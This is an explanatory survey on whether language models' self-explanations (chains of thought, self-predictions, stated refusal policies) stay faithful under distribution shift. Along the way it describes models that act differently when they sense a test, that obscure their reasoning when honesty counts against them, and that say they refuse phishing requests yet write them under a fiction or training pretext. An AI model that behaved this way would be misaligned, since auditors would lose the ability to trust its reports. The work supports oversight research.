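# How faithful self-explanations of language models fail under distribution shift

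## What a faithful self-explanation is, and what can shift

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People can ask a model about its own behavior, such as why it gave an answer, what it would do in a slightly different case, or which requests it turns down. The model's replies to these questions are self-explanations. They are easy to obtain and take no technical training to read, so a doctor can use one to check a diagnosis and a safety researcher can use one to look for signs of misconduct. But self-explanations can be false, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that convincing but wrong ones lead people to trust the model more than they have reason to.

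A self-explanation may match a model's behavior for a long time, then fail when someone relies on it for a different kind of case. Statisticians call the difference between two such sets of cases a distribution shift. The term more often refers to the difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which it later has to perform, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines it this way. For self-explanations, the shift that matters is between the cases used to test the explanation and the cases in which someone relies on it.

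### Four kinds of self-explanation

The most familiar kind is a reason given afterwards. A model answers "yes" to the question whether eagles can fly and then adds that all birds can fly, to borrow an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, adds the three sides, and answers 30. Chen and colleagues conjectured that such reasoning is more likely to reveal how the model decided, because the model has already written it when it produces the answer. On hard problems, the model may need the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading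 models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text that the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. Easy problems don't require this, and a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to. The evaluation group METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story the model tells about itself.

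In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own response before giving it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ask a model, for example, whether its output would be even or odd if it were asked to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. They then send it only the sequence in a separate conversation and compare its output with the prediction. They ask about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the sequence.

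The last kind is the stated policy, the rule a model gives when someone asks which requests it refuses. For example, a model might say it refuses every request to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into handing over their passwords. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) translates such statements into logical form. An absolute rule reads "for every request x in category C, refuse x". A conditional rule makes an exception under a stated condition, such as an educational purpose, and an adaptive rule also takes into account the framing, such as whether the request is presented as fiction. Each form gives a definite prediction for a given request. Mittal treats the statement only as what the model will articulate, not as the policy inside the model. The actual policy, the model's pattern of refusing and complying in response to real requests, has to be measured separately.

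### Faithfulness and plausibility

All four kinds of explanation can persuade people without accurately describing the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge, worse than no explanation at all.

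Human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because people would need to understand the model already to judge this, and then they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve users' decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

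Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process and compare it with the explanation, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. The most widely useful proxy is prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The second patient is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that tests whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation implies. An explanation's simulatability is how well an observer who has it can predict the model's other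 answers.

If an explanation implies answers that the model does not give, it does not describe how the model decides. Even if the model gives every implied answer, the explanation may still be wrong, because two different procedures can agree on every case tried. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) therefore treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, not of internal faithfulness, and warns that a language model acting as the observer may predict well without using the explanation. Chen and colleagues instead class simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a human has to do the predicting. Their example is a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of the model but useless to a reader.

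A failed prediction does not necessarily mean that the model's explanation left something out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways reading a chain of thought can go wrong: the text may lack the needed information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or it may be clear but the reader may draw the wrong conclusion. Only the first is plainly a defect in what the model disclosed.

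### An explanation as a rule with an error rate

Prediction makes it possible to treat any self-explanation as a rule. Write f(x) for the model's actual answer to input x, and h(x) for the answer that a careful reader would infer from the explanation. Following Chen and colleagues, h(x) may also take the value "cannot tell": the remark that all birds can fly implies an answer about penguins and none about submarines. For any collection of cases D, the explanation's error is then

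error on D = the share of cases in D with h(x) ≠ f(x), among those where h(x) is not "cannot tell".

Let P be the cases used to test an explanation, and Q the cases where someone relies on it. The test estimates the error on P, but the person relying on the explanation needs to know the error on Q.

The errors on P and Q can differ widely even if neither the model nor its explanation changes. Suppose the model that claims to refuse all phishing requests receives 1,000 of them in a test, refuses 990, and complies with the ten that ask for the email as part of a scene in a novel. The error on P is 1 percent. If novel scenes make up a fifth of the requests in actual use and the model complies with those too, the error on Q is 20 percent. Almost every explanation has some such weak spot. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must differ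 from the model somewhere. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a small shift toward a region where a simplified explanation is systematically wrong is enough to expose the error. Neither work concludes that explanations are worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness on a scale instead of declaring it present or absent, with separate grades for different regions of the input space, so that an explanation may count as good enough for one sort of case and not for another.

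An explanation can also have a low error rate because it implies very little. For example, "I consider each request on its merits" is hard to refute but gives an auditor no information. Mittal classes such statements as opaque and excludes them from the scoring, but reports how common they are. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the explanation covers.

### What can shift

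The mildest change is in the inputs. For example, the auditor tested short requests in English, but users send long ones in Portuguese. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night. The model hasn't changed, but the test didn't cover the part of its behavior that now matters. A broader sample would have helped.

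An adversary also brings new inputs, but picks them because they make the rule fail. The standard example is a jailbreak, a request worded so that a model does what its safety training should prevent. Average error doesn't measure how often the rule fails against an adversary. If the error on P is 1 percent, someone who draws requests at random from P will see about one failure in a hundred, but someone who has found the novel-scene trick and uses nothing else will see a failure every time. Protecting against that person requires a worst-case claim, which covers every case, including the most damaging.

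Stakes and incentives can change while the wording of a request stays the same. A model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it does elsewhere. An honest account of its behavior may also count against it, for instance because its developer would train the behavior away. Such changes can alter the explanation as well as the behavior, whereas a change of topic is less likely to alter both. Mayne and colleagues call the relation between benign settings, where a model has no clear incentive to misreport, and malicious ones, where it may try to obscure its reasoning, an important unanswered question, and more tests in benign settings would not answer it.

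Finally, the model itself may change. Developers retrain and replace models, often under the same product name, so an explanation collected in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June. The same inputs can then produce different answers, which statisticians call concept shift. Binder and colleagues test this by changing a model's behavior through further training and checking whether its self-predictions match its new behavior or still describe the old.

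### One stated rule, four outcomes

The model described earlier says it refuses every request for a phishing email. Users now frame these requests as exercises for training office staff. An auditor sends the model such requests and, in a fresh conversation, asks it again what its policy on them is.

The model may write the emails and still state that it refuses them all. Its behavior has changed but its explanation has not, which is the clearest failure of faithfulness. It is also the most dangerous, because anyone who relies on the explanation won't guard against the emails.

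The reverse can also happen, where the model now says that it helps with staff training but keeps refusing to. A safety benchmark that counts only harmful compliance would record no problem, even though trainers who believed the model would be worse off. The explanation is still unfaithful, and it shows an auditor that the model's statements can change independently of its behavior.

Suppose instead that the model says it helps with staff training and does so, even when the "exercise" is an obvious pretext. Its explanation and behavior have changed together. The behavior may be bad, but the explanation is faithful and gives fair warning, though only to those who ask. The statement on file from the first audit is now false, so an organization that stores self-explanations gets less protection than one that keeps collecting them.

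In the remaining case the behavior becomes random: the auditor sends the identical request ten times and gets five refusals and five emails. A rule that predicts a single answer for this request can be right at most half the time. For any request, the lowest error such a rule can reach is one minus the probability of the model's most likely answer, and Mayne and colleagues estimate this minimum by collecting many answers to the same question. Only error above the minimum is due to the explanation. But an explanation can reach the minimum and still be false. "I always refuse" predicts individual answers here as well as any fixed rule could, yet it misdescribes the model, while "I comply about half the time" is true although it predicts no particular answer. An auditor cannot distinguish these situations from a single run, which is one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position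 paper on self-explanations, calls for faithfulness tests that allow for models whose answers vary between runs.

Whether an explanation is faithful does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. If a model says that all birds can fly and then answers "yes" when asked whether penguins can, it is wrong about penguins but faithful to its explanation. If it answers "no", it is correct, but it has shown that it does not follow the rule it stated. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude correct answers supplied by humans when measuring faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes just as well as for its successes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) adds that an account can match a model closely and still miss what is true of the task.

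### The case for doubt, and the reply

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case against trusting written reasoning. It defines faithfulness more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, because it also requires the reasoning to be sound, which would rule out the penguin example above. Its central argument does not depend on this extra requirement. A transformer computes through many components in parallel. Given 24 ÷ 3, it may simultaneously recall the result as a memorized fact, recognize 24 from the multiplication table for 8, and work out the division. A chain of thought is one sequence of sentences, so it can follow at most one of these paths. The paths are also redundant. If one fails, another can produce the same answer, so a written step may have had no influence on the outcome. Because this mismatch comes from the architecture,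 Barez and colleagues expect it to persist across model sizes and training methods. They conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that anyone relying on one should first verify, by intervening on the text or on the model's internals, that the stated steps caused the answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* raises the same doubt about self-explanations in general. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to that process. Asking it to explain may also change its decision.

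Other researchers accept most of this but dispute the conclusion. Korbak and colleagues agree that chains of thought are incomplete, but argue that they need not represent the whole reasoning process to be useful as one of several safety layers. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers, so the two camps are not far apart. METR calls consistent faithfulness in all scenarios "a very high bar" that most safety analyses may not require. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an incomplete explanation is not necessarily unfaithful, because any account in words has to compress a distributed computation, and leaving something out differs from misrepresenting it. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Mayne and colleagues hold that imperfect explanations "should not be discarded" as long as they help observers predict the model's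 behavior, an improvement known as simulatability gain.

The argument from parallel computation bears on distribution shift because whether an omission matters depends on the cases in which the model is used. Suppose a model weighs both chest pain and age in diagnosing heart disease, but its explanation mentions only chest pain. If every patient in the test was about sixty, the explanation predicts the model's answers perfectly because age never varied. It starts to fail when the clinic admits thirty-year-olds. An incomplete explanation can thus be good enough on P and badly misleading on Q, and the test on P would not reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues are right that fluent reasoning gives no assurance against this, though their critics are also right that the explanation can still be useful for the sixty-year-olds. Korbak and colleagues, who are among those critics, concede that when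 a task does not require written reasoning, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch some misbehavior, but harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

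## Prediction tests on inputs close to the explained one

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's self-explanations help an observer predict its other answers, using 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They checked each explanation on a case that closely resembles the one it explains. These conditions are favorable, so if an explanation fails here, there is little reason to trust it on unfamiliar inputs.

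### How the test works

The reference model, whose explanations are being tested, receives a short description of a case, such as a patient's age, sex, chest pain and cholesterol, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The researchers then take a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. Another language model, the predictor, reads both cases and the answer to the first, and predicts the reference model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The reference model then answers the second case itself, and the researchers count how many predictions were right.

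Six of the seven datasets describe people: patients who may have heart disease, diabetes or recurring breast cancer, employees who may quit, residents who may earn over $50,000, and bank customers who may open a deposit. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Each dataset has 1,000 pairs of cases, and the results are averages over five predictor models.

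Using existing cases avoids the unrealistic inputs that earlier tests can create by inserting random words or changing one feature at a time. A model's answers on such inputs reveal little about how it treats real ones. When Mayne and colleagues applied one of these earlier methods to the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

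NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The numerator is the improvement from the explanation, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed 10 of 30 points of error, so the score is one third. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same score. A score of 1 means that predictors make no mistakes with the explanation, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that they do better without it.

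### What the explanations add

Explanations from all 18 models made the predictors more accurate. Without explanations, the predictors were right 64 to 75% of the time, depending on the reference model, and with them 70 to 82%. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%, below several far smaller models. Gemma 3 4B was right only about half the time on the six datasets that have correct answers, so a model that often answers wrongly can still give a useful explanation of how it reaches its answers.

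Chains of thought were no more useful for prediction than explanations addressed to the user. For the Qwen 3 models they were less useful, perhaps because they were over five times as long and the relevant part was harder to find. Chen and colleagues also found no clear difference between chains of thought and reasons given afterwards, contrary to their conjecture. But both studies used fairly simple questions, so the result may not hold for problems that require written reasoning.

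Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect different answers when two cases differ slightly. Without the explanation, they predicted a change in 17 to 39% of the cases where the reference model gave the same answer, and with it in 12 to 20%. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and also gained less. Based on the appendix figures, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2% as a predictor, a normalized gain of about 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9%, or 34%. A capable overseer may therefore benefit less from self-explanations than the averages suggest.

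To test whether any sensible text supporting the first answer would have helped the predictors just as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for the three best models of each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
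|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon quit. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5 to low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. A second woman had a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second woman when given that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when given the other model's.

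Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of self-explanations could come partly from the models reading their own reasoning before explaining, but the Gemma 3 models show it too, and they don't reason at length first. This counts against the view that an outsider could explain a model just as well. The advantage is small, though, because another model's explanation produced 88 to 95% of the gain. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore available to any competent model that knew the case and the answer.

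### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, with rates of 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The name is a little too strong, because an explanation is counted even if the predictors would have been wrong without it, and some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

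In other cases, the explanation is clearly at fault. In one dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus 4.5 appealed to "the principle of not taking active measures" to harm others, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, both models swerved, so the men died in both versions. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that the models would stay on course again.

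An explanation can also mislead by leaving out features that affect the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000 and called her occupation the decisive factor. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between women and men but did not mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted less than $50,000. Because both features changed at once, the pair does not show which one mattered.

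Despite such cases, the data as a whole don't support the idea that models hide their use of sensitive attributes. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age differed between the two cases as when they did not. They were 1.6 times as common when education differed as when it did not, and in the breast cancer task they were 1.83 times as common when radiation therapy differed. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to difficulty putting task-relevant judgments into words rather than to concealment.

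A model's stated confidence gives users one rough warning sign. Explanations that models marked as high-confidence improved prediction by 11.9 points, while those marked as low-confidence improved it by only 4.5, though models seldom chose the low mark. Stated confidence did not track whether the answer was right.

### Differences between domains and distances

The normalized gain varied widely by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where predictors would have done better without its explanations. The other Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models also had clearly negative scores on the dilemmas. Gains were also low in a further test on questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

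Checking Gemma 3 12B's explanations on medical records would not have revealed that they mislead on ethical questions. The size of this contrast is uncertain. The ethical dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers had to build those pairs by a different procedure, and the datasets also vary in difficulty. Mayne and colleagues hesitate to draw practical conclusions from the ranking.

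Within a domain, explanations become less useful as the cases differ more. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers drew new pairs from the six datasets about people, allowing up to one, three or five features to differ, and repeated the test with Qwen3-32B. The normalized gain fell steadily as more features were allowed to differ, although explanations still helped. This is the study's most direct evidence on distribution shift, but the shift is mild. The records have 8 to 13 features, so cases that differ in five of them are quite unlike each other, but the dataset, question and format stay the same. The experiment can't show how fast the gain would fall for a new kind of question.

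### How much of the shortfall is randomness

A gain of about 35% leaves roughly two thirds of the predictors' errors. Some of these errors come from randomness in the model's answers, which no explanation could help predict. To find out how many, Mayne and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B and calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that always names the model's most likely answer, which is the highest expected score any predictor could achieve.

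For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6% and the ceiling was 77.8%. Explanations raised the real predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, while the imaginary predictor would reach about 93.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 6.4 of the 18.6 points of error that remained with explanations, and the other 12.2 have some other cause. Gemma 3 27B was more consistent, with a ceiling of 91.0% and a measured gain of 34.9%, so most of its remaining error also has a cause other than randomness.

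Some of the remaining errors depend on which predictor reads the explanations. When given explanations, the two strongest predictors were right 83 to 84% of the time, compared with 77 to 80% for the other three.

The test also can't reward a model for admitting that it is undecided. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked a case "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". That may have been true, but a single answer isn't enough to tell whether the choice was arbitrary.

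### Why distant cases are hard to interpret

When test cases are further from the original, a wrong prediction has more possible causes. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Chen and colleagues' instructions for generating test questions. A model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. It answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The explanation makes it clear that the method is to compare weights, but to predict the answer, an observer also has to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill. If the model has that weight wrong, the prediction fails even though the model followed its stated method.

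Chen and colleagues recognized that if a model doesn't believe that pigs are omnivores, it can claim that omnivores can use chopsticks and still deny that pigs can, without contradicting itself. They told their human judges to stick to the model's explanation and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge, since checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. Most users would read an explanation this way, so the resulting error rate is a fair guide to how often users mispredict the model's answers, but a poor guide to whether the model misdescribed its own reasoning.

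A model can also fail on such questions when its explanation already contains the fact it needs. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. Across such questions, judges who followed GPT-4's explanations predicted its answers correctly 81 to 84% of the time. The study had no comparison without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. Explanations that people rated as more plausible were no better for prediction (the correlation was about 0.01).

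Close cases test the explanation cleanly but reveal little about new situations. Distant cases resemble real use, but a failure on them could have more than one cause, so it is unclear why Qwen3-32B's gain fell with distance.

### People as predictors

The predictors so far have mostly been language models, but many explanations are meant for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions on general knowledge. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of only about 5% by the formula above. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

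Language models that did the same task seemed to gain much more, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. Much of GPT-3.5's gain comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, the explanation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7%, but it also raised the share of questions on which the model guessed from 56.6 to 91.4%. When it guessed, it was right 84.3% of the time without the explanation and 88.2% with it. The human participants and the predictors of Mayne and colleagues had to answer every question, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

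The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy more than the explanation did. People did worst when the follow-up changed something the original question had taken for granted. For example, the original might ask whether the king of France visited Berlin, and the follow-up whether the president would visit if France had a president instead. People answered 36% of these follow-ups correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than chance. One participant noted that GPT-4 had made its answer depend on "all conditions" aligning, and could not tell whether the answer would still hold once a condition had changed. Other participants reasoned their way from a correct prediction to a wrong one. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

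The study is small, and GPT-4 is an old model. But the study's human and model judges agreed on only about 60% of the yes-or-no predictions they both made, so an explanation that is useful to a language model may not be equally useful to a person.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

Another way to test self-knowledge is to have the model write the counterfactual. A doctor might ask what would have to change for a high-risk patient to count as low-risk, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would be enough. Researchers then give the edited case to the same model in a fresh conversation. The edit is valid if the model now answers "low-risk". It is also minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the answer, and it then shows the point at which the model's answer switches.

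Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties exactly. They built three small datasets that contain every combination of two to four features, such as the 1,920 combinations of age and education in a task about income. They asked the model about every combination, so they knew where its answers change and could find the smallest edit that would have changed the answer.

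When the seven models could edit freely, nearly all their edits were valid, but most were far too large. The edits by OpenAI's o3 were all valid, but on average they overshot the decision boundary by 16% of the dataset's full range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This tells a user almost nothing, because they would already expect the model to call that house expensive.

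When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models erred by making edits too small rather than too large. On the income task, average validity (the share of edits that changed the answer) fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested whether an unstable decision boundary or difficult arithmetic could explain the failures. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording, which suggests that instability was not the main cause. The arithmetic was not too hard either, at least for the strongest models, since o3 always identified the closest of four cases. The models seemed not to attempt self-prediction. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning on house prices included an attempt to predict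 its own answer to the edited case, and the reasoning often referred to the judge as if it were some other model. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

Results on other tasks are similar. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to rewrite inputs so that the models would then give a specified new answer. On school mathematics, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a problem about a box of sweets whose answer was 16 pounds, then had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the right answer 22, and then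 answered 26. Models gave the target answer much more often on these problems when the earlier conversation, including the target, stayed in context while they solved the revised version. Tests that keep the conversation in context therefore partly measure whether a model can repeat a number it has just seen.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The tasks may explain why size helped here and general ability did not in the tabular study. Replacing "terrible" with "great" changes a review so much that the edit can work even if the model can't predict how small a change would be enough. The study also tried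 having the model first name the key evidence and then edit only that. The edits became smaller and agreed better with what human annotators considered important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the explanations were also less faithful, because overall the edits changed the model's answer less often.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

These findings are compatible with the positive results of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, because predicting a model's answers and locating its dividing line are different tasks. Suppose a model calls patients high-risk if their blood pressure is 128 or more, and explains its verdict on a patient at 150 by citing high blood pressure. A predictor will correctly expect the same answer at 165 and a different one at 105. It may go wrong in the 120s and 130s, but few test cases fall there, and in the 2026 study the descriptions gave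 only broad categories such as "normal blood pressure". To give the smallest edit that changes the answer, however, the model has to locate the threshold at 128.

The predictor also uses its own knowledge, which makes it right about 70% of the time before it sees the explanation. It needs only a hint from the explanation about what this particular model emphasizes. A model that edits its own input gets no help from a predictor's knowledge.

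A self-explanation can therefore be a fair guide to which features matter and in which direction, but unreliable for borderline cases, which are the ones that interest someone looking for a way around a model's rules. The models in the editing studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are probably out of date, but newer models would still lack an incentive to learn self-prediction unless developers trained for it.

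### What the prediction test leaves open

Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of counterfactuals and predictors, and that they have applied it only to questions with a few fixed answers, not to free text. They also warn that, as an average-case measure, it may not give enough assurance where safety requires worst-case guarantees. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28.4%, but 6.4% of its explanations misled every predictor, and the score doesn't identify those explanations in advance.

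The models also had no clear reason to misreport how they judged a patient or a bank customer. In more than 145,000 explanations, the researchers found only six with marked signs that the model suspected a test. Four of these came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had recognized the diabetes dataset. The gains therefore describe models that were apparently trying to explain themselves.

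## Training experiments tested on new tasks and new cues

Several research groups have trained models to describe their own behavior accurately, and the models' explanations improved, at least on cases like those in the training data. It is harder to determine how far the improvement extends. Held-out cases, which researchers keep out of training, can be new questions of a familiar type or a different task altogether.

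### Earlier studies outside the training domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar data. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to classify reviews from one source as positive or negative, then tested it on reviews from other sources. The explanations came from five attribution methods, which calculate how much each word contributed to the model's answer, rather than from the model itself. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the highest-scoring words and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They also kept only those words and checked whether the model stayed confident.

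The scores often rose on unfamiliar text, which Chrysostomou and Aletras had not expected. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the deletion score of the attribution method DeepLift was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, and 0.21 and 0.23 on two unfamiliar collections. But the score for deleting random words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage over chance was 0.04 on all three. The scores probably rose because the model's answers on unfamiliar text were easier to change, whichever words were deleted. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on new data only if it beats random deletion, which only one of the five methods did consistently.

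Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, measured the quality of self-explanations but not their faithfulness, that is, whether the models used the reasons they gave. They trained two models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give an answer with an explanation, and tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to check claims against evidence, and to find unsupported statements in summaries. Human raters saw the correct answer and judged whether the explanation justified it. For the full set of models and datasets, the researchers used an automatic score that correlates moderately with such ratings (about 0.48). Explanations were less convincing on claims and summaries than on sentence pairs. The model with the best explanations averaged 44 out of 100 on sentence pairs, 29 on claims and 20 on summaries,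 which had the longest source texts.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that written reasoning works well on problems like those in the training data and degrades sharply when the task, length or format changes. But this result concerns the correctness of the reasoning, not its faithfulness.

### Learning to name the word that mattered

No explanations known to be faithful are available for training models, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built approximate ones from the models' own behavior in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding how two sentences relate, and sorting news by topic.

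Suppose the model labels the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative. The researchers masked one word at a time and measured how much less probable the model's answer became:

influence of a word = probability of the answer with the full sentence − probability of the same answer with the word masked

The training explanation was based on the most influential word, here "hate", and took one of three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it repeats the sentence with the word masked. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word with one that should change its answer, such as "love". An explanation passed if editing the input accordingly changed the model's answer in a separate conversation.

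On tweets, even the constructed explanations passed only 30 to 44% of the time, presumably because the rest of the sentence often supports the same answer. Training on them still raised the larger model's pass rate on new tweets, from 14 to 26% for attribution, from 11 to 20% for redaction, and from 30 to 60% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct labels instead brought no such improvement, so the gain didn't come from practice at the task. But training on explanations didn't always help. After training on sentence pairs, the larger model's pass rate for counterfactuals on new pairs fell from 24 to 19%.

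Doi and colleagues then tested the larger model on tasks for which it had seen no training explanations. After the model learned to name the important words in tweets, its pass rate rose by 0.072 on sentence pairs and by 0.044 on news topics. Training directly on those tasks had raised it by 0.122 and 0.096, so roughly half the benefit carried over. Redaction and counterfactual training did not reliably help on new tasks. Both styles require the model to produce an edited sentence, which may depend more on the task than naming a word does.

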